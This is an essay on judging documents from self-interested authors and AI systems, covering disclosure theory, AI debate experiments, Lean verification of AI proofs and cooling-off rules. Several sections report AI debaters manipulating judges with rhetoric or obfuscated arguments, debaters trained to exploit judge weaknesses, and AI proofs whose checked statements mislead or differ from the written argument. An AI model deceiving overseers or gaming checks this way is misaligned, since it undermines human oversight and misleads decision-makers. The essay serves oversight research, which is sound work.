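Suppose a seller's product passed three of its ten tests and failed seven. The seller shows only the three passes to a naive buyer, who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the product was good. The buyer assumes these are all the results and raises that estimate to 85%. A rival supplier who has all ten results then shows the buyer the seven failures. The buyer's estimate drops below 0.01%, exactly where it would be if they had seen all ten results from the start.

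Competition also protects a good product. Suppose the product passed nine tests and failed one. The rival will show the failure, and if the seller shows just three passes, the buyer will be only 54% sure that the product is good. The seller therefore has a reason to show the other six passes, which raises the buyer's belief to about 98%. The buyer doesn't need to suspect anyone or know how many tests there were.

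The second condition is easy to miss. If the rival's product has the same dangerous battery as the seller's, the buyer should buy neither, but neither supplier gains by mentioning the battery. The buyer needs a third party who profits from finding faults in both products.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, show that the parties need to prove surprisingly little if the decision-maker knows that they want conflicting decisions.

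### When evidence is costly or hard to check

Competition works less well when the parties can lie. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two equally well-informed parties who want opposite decisions and can misreport the facts, but at a loss that grows with the size of the lie. Both tell the truth when one option is much better than the other, but in closer cases both sometimes lie. The decision-maker may then do better with an inquisitorial procedure, in which a court investigates for itself, than with an adversarial one.

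Honest evidence can also be expensive, since somebody has to find and prepare the documents. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who cannot lie but can hide what they know. If disclosure is costly, the decision-maker assumes that a silent party's evidence is worse than it may be. A second party's evidence will tend to correct that impression, so the first has less reason to pay for disclosure. The decision-maker can end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one.

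If hiding evidence is costly, the effect reverses. A party that stays silent looks better than it should, but the other side's evidence may correct that impression, so both disclose more. Adding a party then always helps the judge. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Their result suggests paying a rebutter for disclosing errors and penalising the author for omissions.

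Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested competition between speakers with 324 people at a university. Listeners answered multiple-choice maths problems after hearing from two "experts", fellow participants who had seen the answer. One expert earned money when listeners were right and the other when they were wrong, but listeners did not know which was which. The table compares the listeners' results with those of people who answered alone.

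| What the experts did | Rise in the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Named an answer each, the same or different | 14 percentage points (possibly zero) |
| Named answers and exchanged reasons | 44 points |
| Named answers, with a $1 fine for lying | 51 points |
| Named answers, with a 50% chance that the experimenter corrected any lies | 23 points |
| The same, with a $1 fine if caught | 46 points |

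On average, hearing two answers without reasons helped little, if at all. It did help when both experts gave the same answer, which was nearly always right. Even though the expert who wanted listeners to fail lied every time, exchanging reasons helped a lot, probably because people can check a reason about a maths problem themselves. The $1 fine worked even though a successful lie could earn the expert about $5.50.

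### From a proposal to experiments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not judge directly. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. They had tested the idea only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits.

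Early debates about reading-comprehension questions often failed to make judges more accurate, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Results improved when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges with one adviser made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

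In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, again with a text the judge could not see. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 60%. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks and found that the benefit depended on what the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate seems better at giving a judge new evidence than at improving the judge's reasoning about evidence they already have.

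In the hidden-text experiments, debaters could quote the text, and software marked a quotation as verified if the words matched exactly. This gave judges some evidence that neither side could fake, as Milgrom and Roberts's argument requires.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose one side quotes an engineer's report that "the pump passed every pressure test". The software, which blocks invented quotations, verifies this one and so makes the claim more convincing. It doesn't detect selective quotation, so the other side has to expose it by quoting the next sentence, where the engineer reports running every test at half the rated pressure.

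### Debates about disputed and unfamiliar claims

More recent studies have tested judges who start with false beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, using sources the researchers supplied, and the judge could question them. In other sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

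In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total and also tested AI judges.

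| Judges | Correct before and after one adviser | Correct before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, in Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Carro and colleagues | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |

In both studies, debate helped people and a single adviser did not. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of judges who began with the right answer still had it after a single adviser argued against it.

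The debates also left judges with more realistic confidence than a single adviser did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Judges with one adviser would therefore have scored better by always saying 50%, and judges who heard a debate did only slightly better than that.

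The gains from debate are modest. The 57.6% in Carro and colleagues' study is not far above chance. Combining several judges' votes helped more than debate alone. When small groups of judges read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. Stronger models have since appeared, but an organisation should still test a model on questions with known answers before using it to judge debates.

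### A skilled debater on the wrong side

If judges reward good rhetoric, the better debater may win even when wrong. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and could not invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit the judge's first impressions.

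Across 369 judges, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it. It helped the wrong side as well as the right one. If a judge would otherwise be right 60% of the time, a shift of that size towards the wrong side would reduce this to about 51%. Debate alone is therefore not a sound procedure, because an author's wording can still make the judge more likely to err.

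However, the design gave the manipulated side an unusual advantage. Liu and colleagues left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent answered the original argument and could not point out the fallacy or the padding. They also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. A live opponent might remove some of the effect, but the study cannot measure how much.

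A judge probably does worse when it hears only one side than when it hears a debate. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often, on average, when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect, so an author can mislead a judge without special skill in persuasion.

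Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. This suggests that skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one when both have it and the judge can see verified quotations. However, Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training debaters to win improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

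*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors and interests that both debaters share

Two copies of one model may miss the same flaw. Debate still helped in the experiments by Rahman and Carro, where both debaters were copies of the same model. But the researchers told each copy which answer to defend, and one of the two answers was always right. Assigning opposite sides can overcome a shared opinion, but the debate will still leave out any fact that neither copy knows or thinks to look for.

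Using a different company's model may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them, though the answer key may be wrong in some of these cases. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

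Mixing models helps in some settings. In Carro and colleagues' study, discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies of one model.

Shared blind spots matter most when a rebutter says it found nothing. Suppose half of all reports contain a serious error. If a rebutter finds 80% of these errors and never reports one that isn't there, then after it finds nothing, the reader's estimate of the chance that the report contains an error should fall from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the rebutter shares most of the author's blind spots and finds only 20% of the errors, the estimate should fall only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. An organisation can estimate the rebutter's success rate by giving it old reports whose errors are known.

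Debaters may also share an interest. A supplier's model might be lenient toward another product from the same supplier, and two models trained to please the same customer might both avoid a conclusion the customer dislikes. The rebutter should therefore work for someone who loses nothing if the document fails.

### Long arguments that cost more to refute than to make

A debater can hide one false step in a long argument. If the opponent can tell that the argument contains an error but can't locate it, the judge may side with the first debater.

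In the original theory of debate, the honest side might need an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, 50² steps is 2,500, while 2⁵⁰ steps is about a quadrillion.

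A dishonest debater could still break a claim into parts in such a way that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, proposes a different set of roles:

1. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
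4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something simple enough for the judge to check.

The estimator only has to give odds that the prover cannot beat, which it can do without finding the flaw. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the estimator suspects that about one step in a hundred is wrong, but can't tell which. It can give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the conclusion needs every step and errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

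This example also shows the method's limit. If the estimate for each step had been 99.9%, the chance would be about 90%. The guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions barely change when the estimates change slightly, which excludes long chains in which every step is essential. The result is mathematical, so it doesn't show how well people would judge such debates.

A judge evaluating a document should not let its length work in the author's favor. The judge can require the author to name the few claims on which the conclusion depends, and count any claim that the author cannot support briefly as unproven. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* takes a similar approach, in which two models work together to reduce a dispute to a few simple points that a weak judge can check.

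### Judges who split the difference

A judge who hears two conflicting accounts may assume the truth lies halfway between them. Suppose a repair will cost €100,000. The author, who wants approval, says €60,000, and an honest rebutter says €100,000. A judge who splits the difference will budget €80,000, so the author gains by understating the cost. The rebutter could bring the budget back to €100,000 only by claiming €140,000, and a judge who expects such exaggeration will trust neither side.

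The experiments with AI debaters provide little evidence on this problem because they made judges choose between two answers. Requiring such a choice is also the simplest remedy. If the parties disagree about a number, the judge can adopt the figure with better support instead of averaging the two. A side that exaggerates then risks losing the point completely.

Penalties for exaggeration also help. In Vaccari's model, a judge who hears from two evenly matched sides should follow the one that makes the more extreme claim, because bigger lies carry bigger penalties. If lies carry no penalty, the judge doesn't have this reason to believe an extreme claim.

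### What a written rebuttal needs

Most decisions don't justify a live debate, but a decision-maker can get much of the benefit by commissioning a written rebuttal. Five conditions make the rebuttal more likely to be useful.

The rebutter should neither have helped write the document nor report to anyone who did. If the rebutter and the author are both AI systems, the rebutter should at least be a different model and should not see the author's instructions or earlier conversation. It also needs a real stake in finding errors, since people who only play devil's advocate tend to be less useful than sincere dissenters.

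A rebutter who sees only the document can criticise its logic but can't find the seven test results it omits. The author should hand over everything they consulted, including what they left out, and the rebutter should be free to search for other sources.

**Payment for errors found.** A rebutter paid a flat fee can collect it by quickly reporting that it found nothing, and paying for every objection encourages trivial ones. Suppose instead that the rebutter earns €500 for each error that a third person confirms against the sources and loses €100 for each objection that fails. It then makes money on average only from objections with more than a one in six chance of being confirmed. If the rebutter is an AI, the money goes to whoever runs it, which gives them a reason to choose a capable model and let it search thoroughly.

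**Equal length.** The number of claims alone can persuade a judge, so both sides' arguments should have the same length limit. Attached evidence should not count toward that limit.

Each objection should identify the disputed sentence and quote either a source that contradicts it or a source the author left out. Software can check that the quotations are exact, and the author can reply once by quoting the surrounding text. This requirement doesn't work for errors of judgment, such as an unrealistic forecast, because the objector can only give reasons.

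The decision-maker also needs time to read both sides. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes per claim, so 40 disputed claims would take more than seven hours. The rebutter should therefore focus on claims that could change the decision.

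## Mathematical proofs accepted because a computer has checked them

A judge who hears two AI debaters still has to weigh their words, so skilful wording can change the verdict. Mathematicians can avoid this by using proofs written in a formal language, with a computer program checking every step. In late 2026 experts accepted several AI proofs on this basis, including some they did not fully understand.

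A proof-checking program checks only whether a statement follows from the given assumptions. People must judge what the statement means and whether it matters to their decision.

### How a proof checker works

Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not prime. Checking this by trial division could take more than 20 divisions. If they also state that 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the claim with one multiplication, without having to trust the source of the factors.

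A proof checker does the same for whole theorems. The AI proofs discussed here all use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. It needs three things:

1. **A statement** in a formal language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. **A proof**, which is a chain of steps that each apply a permitted rule, a definition or an earlier theorem.
3. **A kernel**, a small program that tests each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

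To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, the author writes the number as 2*k*, squares it to get 4*k*², and rewrites this as 2 × 2*k*², which is even by definition. If the author wrote 2*k*² instead of 4*k*², the kernel would reject the proof, no matter how persuasive the explanation beside it was.

The software that searches for proofs can be huge and full of faults. According to Lean's manual, these faults don't threaten the result, because the kernel checks whatever the search produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this design principle the de Bruijn criterion. But the kernel can have faults too. While building and verifying a separate checker, Carneiro found a fault that threatened the system's soundness (*Lean4Lean*, 2026). Developers have since fixed it. Running two independently written checkers reduces the risk from such faults, because a false proof would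 have to get past both.

The manual recommends stricter checks for authors who may be trying to cheat, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. It advises the user to write the statement, run the submitted proof in an isolated environment in case it contains harmful code, and check it with an independent checker. Lean's developers list the remaining risks: an error in Lean's logic, a fault in the comparison tool or the isolated environment, a fault shared by all the checkers, and a wrong or misleading statement. None of these depends on how eloquent the author is, so the procedure is sound under assumptions its designers have written down.

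### Accepting a proof before understanding it

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between subatomic particles, but mathematicians had never shown that its equations define a consistent object in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that they do, for the pure form of the theory. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's timetable, according to which the company's models finished the written proof on 9 September and the computer-checkable version, in Lean, on 16 October.

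OpenAI gave the material to five physicists led by David Gross, who declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They could still accept the result because Lean's kernel had checked the steps, so they only had to examine what the steps proved.

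A proof checker cannot show whether earlier researchers received proper credit, because a step is valid whoever thought of it. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. OpenAI left it to the committee to make sure such work gets credit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

The 2008 Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random data. Such data lack the hidden patterns that quantum computers exploit. The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on 6 November 2026. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run.

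UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that he considered the proof correct although he did not fully understand it. He mentioned the Lean check and an explanation by leading researchers who had studied the proof. In this case, the computer verified the proof before people understood it.

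Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) describes what the start-up published with its proof. Two independent implementations of Lean had checked the four main theorems, and anyone can repeat the check. According to the documentation, a human reader must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture, no machine checked the accompanying article, and one theorem relies on a result by other researchers that nobody has formalized in Lean.

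A certificate protects only people who run the check or have good reason to trust whoever did. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an OpenAI proof of one of his favourite problems is correct because there is "supposedly a Lean formalization". This is a reasonable first guess, but anyone whose decision depends on the proof should run the check.

### When the written proof differs from the checked one

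In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they contain different arguments.

For example, one step in the paper limits the size of a certain quantity by using four extra derivatives, which measure how quickly something changes. The closest step in the Lean version needs five, so it proves less. The theorem is still correct, because the Lean version proves it differently. But a mathematician who borrowed the four-derivative step would be relying on one that Lean had not checked. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, which the researchers noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking.

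Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a school-level result, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The result is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. When the researchers asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a proof that passed. Anyone who saw the faulty proof next to the successful check might think the computer had approved the faulty proof.

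Ordinary documents can mislead readers in the same way. The label "all figures verified" on an AI-written report covers the figures but not the sentences that interpret them. At a Royal Society meeting in October, the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard said that AI companies are doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

### A correct theorem that misleads

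Suppose a company defines its profit as revenue minus costs, both in whole euros, and an AI proves in Lean that the profit is never below zero. Lean accepts the proof, and an investor concludes that the company can't lose money.

But the AI has used Lean's natural numbers, which include no negative numbers. Subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A company with revenue of €3 million and costs of €5 million therefore has a "profit" of zero. The theorem is true of profit as the AI defined it, so any checker will accept the proof. If the investor had written the statement using integers, which can be negative, the AI could not have proved it.

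A theorem's name can mislead too. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, announced a Lean theorem named after the full Yang–Mills prize problem, which includes proving a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. The code had no added axioms or missing steps, but it depended on a framework Washburn had invented. The mass gap was still open in November 2026, so the theorem cannot establish what its name suggests.

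Readers also have to look for added assumptions. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, which exposes a missing step or an invented rule. But an author can put an assumption into the statement as a condition, and the list will not show it. In *Lean*, for example, De Moura (2026) describes an AI that translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The statement applies only to files smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes, so a hospital has no guarantee for scans above that size. The theorem also does not establish that compression makes files smaller.

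The meaning of the Yang–Mills result is in dispute for similar reasons. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI has not solved even the existence half of the prize problem. The theory can be constructed from a sequence of approximations. A weak existence proof shows that some of them approach a limit, but not that they all approach the same one. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, for example, the 0s have one limit and the 1s have another. The official description of the problem excludes such a proof unless it also establishes further properties of the limit. The paper with the proof acknowledges that it does not show the limit is unique, as HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports.

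The committee accepted that the Lean statement matched the existence problem, and one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description. This is some evidence against Woit's reading. But Woit's objection is about the wording of the problem, so running the checker again cannot resolve it.

Woit's complaint about another of OpenAI's results is simpler. OpenAI said it had constructed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. If so, OpenAI gave a misleading description of a correct theorem.

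### Whether the theorem bears on the decision

A theorem can be correct and clearly worded but irrelevant to the decision. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* points out that engineers have used the Navier–Stokes equations for a century, and that proving the equations can break down does not change how water moves through a pipe. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the Yang–Mills proof was a very important milestone but unlikely to change how physicists work.

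Because of the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, an investor should now turn down a start-up that promises exponential quantum speed-ups on random data for the kind of question the theorem covers. But the theorem doesn't rule out large speed-ups on data with a useful pattern, so it is no reason to reject every quantum computing company.

Some people also need to understand why a result is true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned little from it. This is a serious loss for researchers who want to build on the methods, though not for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

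### Two facts out of five

Few business or government decisions can be checked by a proof checker such as Lean, though a decision-maker can still disregard any claim that nobody can check. But there is seldom time to check everything, and a document's author will offer the facts that best support their case. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, work out which facts should be enough to persuade the decision-maker.

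In one example, a proposal depends on five facts, each independently true or false with equal probability. The proposal is good if at least three are true. Its author knows all five and wants approval whether or not the proposal is good. The author can show the decision-maker at most two true facts and cannot fake any.

There are 2⁵, or 32, equally likely combinations, and half of them are good. If any two true facts are enough for the decision-maker to accept a proposal, every good proposal passes, but so does every bad proposal with exactly two true facts. There are ten of these, because there are ten ways to choose two facts from five. The rule therefore errs in 10 of 32 cases, or about 31%.

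Suppose the decision-maker divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts only two true facts from the same group. Every good proposal still passes, because at least two of any three true facts must be in the same group. A bad proposal passes only if its two true facts share a group. The pairs that do are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, so the rule errs in 4 of 32 cases, or 12.5%.

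| Rule | Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals rejected | Errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two true facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two facts from the same group | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Any rule of this kind makes at least four errors. There are ten combinations with exactly three true facts. For each one, the rule must either reject a good proposal or accept some pair of its facts. Accepting a pair lets through the bad proposal in which only those two facts are true. Each pair belongs to three of the ten combinations, so three errors can account for at most nine of them.

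The groups work because they make six of the ten possible pairs useless to an author who has nothing else to show, so the groups do not need to mean anything.

The decision-maker can do slightly better by choosing what to check. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study cases where the author makes claims and the decision-maker then checks one. In one example, a request is justified if at least two of three facts are true. The best fixed rule errs in 2 of 8 cases, but asking the author to name two true facts and checking one at random reduces this to 1.5 on average.

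The same approach works with five facts. The author must name three as true, and the decision-maker checks two of those at random. An author with only two true facts has to include a false one, and passes only if the decision-maker doesn't check it, which happens a third of the time. Exactly two facts are true in 10 of the 32 possible combinations, so the average number of errors is 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3 in 32.

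### Announcing the rule and keeping to it

Suppose that the decision-maker requires two true facts from the same group, and an author shows facts 1 and 4, which are true but come from different groups. An author with three true facts could have shown two from the same group. An author who knows the rule and still offers 1 and 4 therefore almost certainly lacks the third true fact that the proposal needs to be good. A decision-maker who ignored how the author chose the facts would wrongly put the chance of a third true fact among the remaining three at 7 in 8.

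This works only if the author knew the rule in advance. Otherwise, an author for whom facts 1, 2 and 4 are true might innocently show 1 and 4, and the decision-maker would reject a good proposal. The decision-maker also has to keep to the rule. Once authors learn that they can get an exception for a mixed pair by arguing well, all ten kinds of proposal with two true facts can be accepted again.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when the only choices are to accept or reject, a perfectly rational decision-maker has no reason to abandon the best rule after seeing the evidence. Committing to the rule in advance then mainly protects people who might reason badly under pressure. When there are three choices, even a perfectly rational decision-maker may need to commit in advance.

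Their three-choice example can describe a fund that offers small and large grants. Suppose 60% of applicants deserve a small grant and have a document that proves it, and 40% deserve a large one but have no document to prove it. All of them want as much money as possible. The fund scores 1 for a right award, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. Its best rule is to give small grants to applicants who show the document and refuse everyone else, which scores 0.6 on average.

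Under that rule, anyone without the document must deserve a large grant, so the fund will want to make an exception. But if applicants expect this, those who have the document will hide it. The fund's best option is then to give everyone a small grant, which scores only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Keeping to the rule is better on average, but it is harsh on the 40% who deserve a large grant and get nothing.

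The 4-in-32 figure also holds only if the author cannot change the facts. An author who can easily make facts 4 and 5 true may do so and neglect the other three. The error rates also change if facts tend to be true together, and the decision-maker should then recalculate them before choosing the groups.

### Turning a document into checkable claims

An organisation can apply the same principle to AI-written documents by allowing only claims that someone could disprove if they were false. The AI must attach evidence to each claim, and the decision-maker ignores the rest of the text.

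| Claim as an AI might write it | Checkable version | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is highly reliable | It delivered 47 of its last 50 orders on time | Customers' delivery records |
| The new software is much faster | It processes the buyer's test file in under 10 seconds | The buyer runs the test |
| Demand will grow strongly | Sales will exceed 12,000 units next year | Past forecasts now, and actual sales later |
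| The town needs this road | The road will save 250,000 hours of travel a year | An independent traffic study |

The main objection is that an author can still mislead by choosing which checkable facts to show, as the seller did with three genuine test passes. The five-fact rule limits this because the decision-maker lists the relevant facts and gives no credit for any that the author does not show. If the author could choose any two facts from a list of 50, almost every proposal would pass. The author should therefore have no say in which facts count, just as with the fields of a template.

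A rule of this kind also favours whatever is easy to measure. A hospital considering a cheaper cleaning contract can check the price immediately, but a nurse may have no figure to support a worry that the new staff will miss infections. The hospital should treat the worry, like an argument that fits no field in a template, as a reason to collect evidence, for example by inspecting wards the contractor already cleans.

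### Forecasts and values

Many decisions depend on forecasts, which nobody can check before the decision has to be made. The decision-maker can check the forecaster's record instead, as auditors do with managers' past estimates. Suppose an AI system has given 50 events an 80% chance, and 30 of them happened. If its forecasts were accurate and the events independent, about 40 should have happened, and the chance of 30 or fewer would be about 1 in 1,000. The decision-maker should put much less trust in the system's next 80% forecast.

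The record must include every forecast, each logged before the outcome was known. Otherwise, the author can pick the 50 that turned out best. The record must also come from the same system answering similar questions. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a good record may belong to a model that nobody uses any more.

When there is no record, the decision-maker can make the author bear some of the cost of being wrong. If a supplier forecasts savings of €200,000 a year, the contract can require the supplier to refund any shortfall. The buyer then doesn't have to judge how convincing the forecast is, but it needs a reliable way to measure the savings and a supplier that can afford the refund. A refund requirement doesn't help when the harm would be irreversible.

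No check can settle a question of values, but an author can be required to separate the values from the arithmetic. Suppose the road in the table would cost €3 million a year and save 250,000 hours of travel. An AI system can state that the road would cost €12 for each hour saved, which anyone can confirm by division, but it shouldn't tell the council that the road is worth building. The councillors should decide whether an hour of travel is worth €12 and how much the woodland in the road's path matters.

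## Waiting periods before a decision takes effect

A council that has just heard a stirring case for a new road could put off its vote for a week. Waiting takes no expertise, and nobody has to find a flaw in the case. It works well against urges that pass, but a false belief can easily outlast it, so how people use the time usually matters more than how long they wait.

### Three days to cancel a doorstep sale

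In the 1960s American lawmakers wanted to protect people from door-to-door sellers, who could wear down customers too polite to make them leave. Sovern (2014) reproduces some of the sellers' scripts in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*. In one, the seller offered a camera programme for "only $9.97 per year" over 15 years, then persuaded the customer to pay $9.97 a month for 15 months instead. Both plans cost about $150 in total, but $9.97 a year sounds like very little.

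The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responded in October 1972 with its Cooling-Off Rule. As the FTC (1995) describes it, anyone selling goods or services worth $25 or more at the door must tell the buyer, aloud and in writing, that they can cancel within three business days. The seller must also provide two copies of a cancellation form and give a full refund to any buyer who cancels. The rule was meant to let people reconsider once the seller had left.

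Few buyers seem to use such rights. In 2010 Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a three-day right to cancel under various laws. Of the 155 that answered and said they gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said that buyers never cancelled and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Buyers seemed to cancel more often when sellers also told them about the right aloud. Among sellers who never mentioned it aloud, 53% reported no cancellations, compared with 27% of those who did.

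Most of these businesses were home-improvement contractors, because firms that sold only door to door had become too rare to survey, and the firms willing to answer may have been more honest than the rest. Low use also may not mean that the right to cancel has little effect. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may be offering better deals because buyers can back out. But he found it implausible that such rare cancellations would deter a dishonest seller.

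A 1981 consumer survey for the FTC suggests another reason. None of the buyers it covered had used the rule to cancel, and about 82% said their goods arrived after the three days were over. Those buyers had time to reconsider, but all they knew about the product was still what the seller had told them.

### Why a right to cancel is weaker than a pause

Someone who has signed a contract has to act to get out of it, and several habits of mind make people less likely to do so. People value things more once they own them. In one experiment that Sovern cites, researchers randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. People also tend to justify choices they have already made.

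Sellers can even use the right to cancel to close a sale, because telling buyers they can change their minds makes it easier for them to say yes. The New Daily's *'Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us'* (2016) describes Australian research in which sellers did this, and test subjects who were offered a cooling-off period almost never cancelled.

The US Congress came close to requiring a pause instead. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before a borrower pledged a home as security. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel within three days after signing, without giving a reason in their report. Consumer advocates later proposed a stronger rule for doorstep sales, under which buyers would owe nothing until they confirmed the purchase in writing.

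Suppose 20 of 100 purchases are mistakes, and half of those 20 buyers realise it within three days. If half of these ten buyers remember that they can cancel, and half of those do so, the right to cancel stops two or three bad purchases. If sales instead lapse unless the buyer confirms them, all ten can stop the purchase by doing nothing. But some people will forget to confirm purchases they still want. If one in ten forgets, the rule will also stop about eight of the 80 good purchases and one more bad one. An organisation that makes approvals lapse therefore needs a reliable reminder, sent by someone other than the person who wants the approval.

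### Delays that changed what people did

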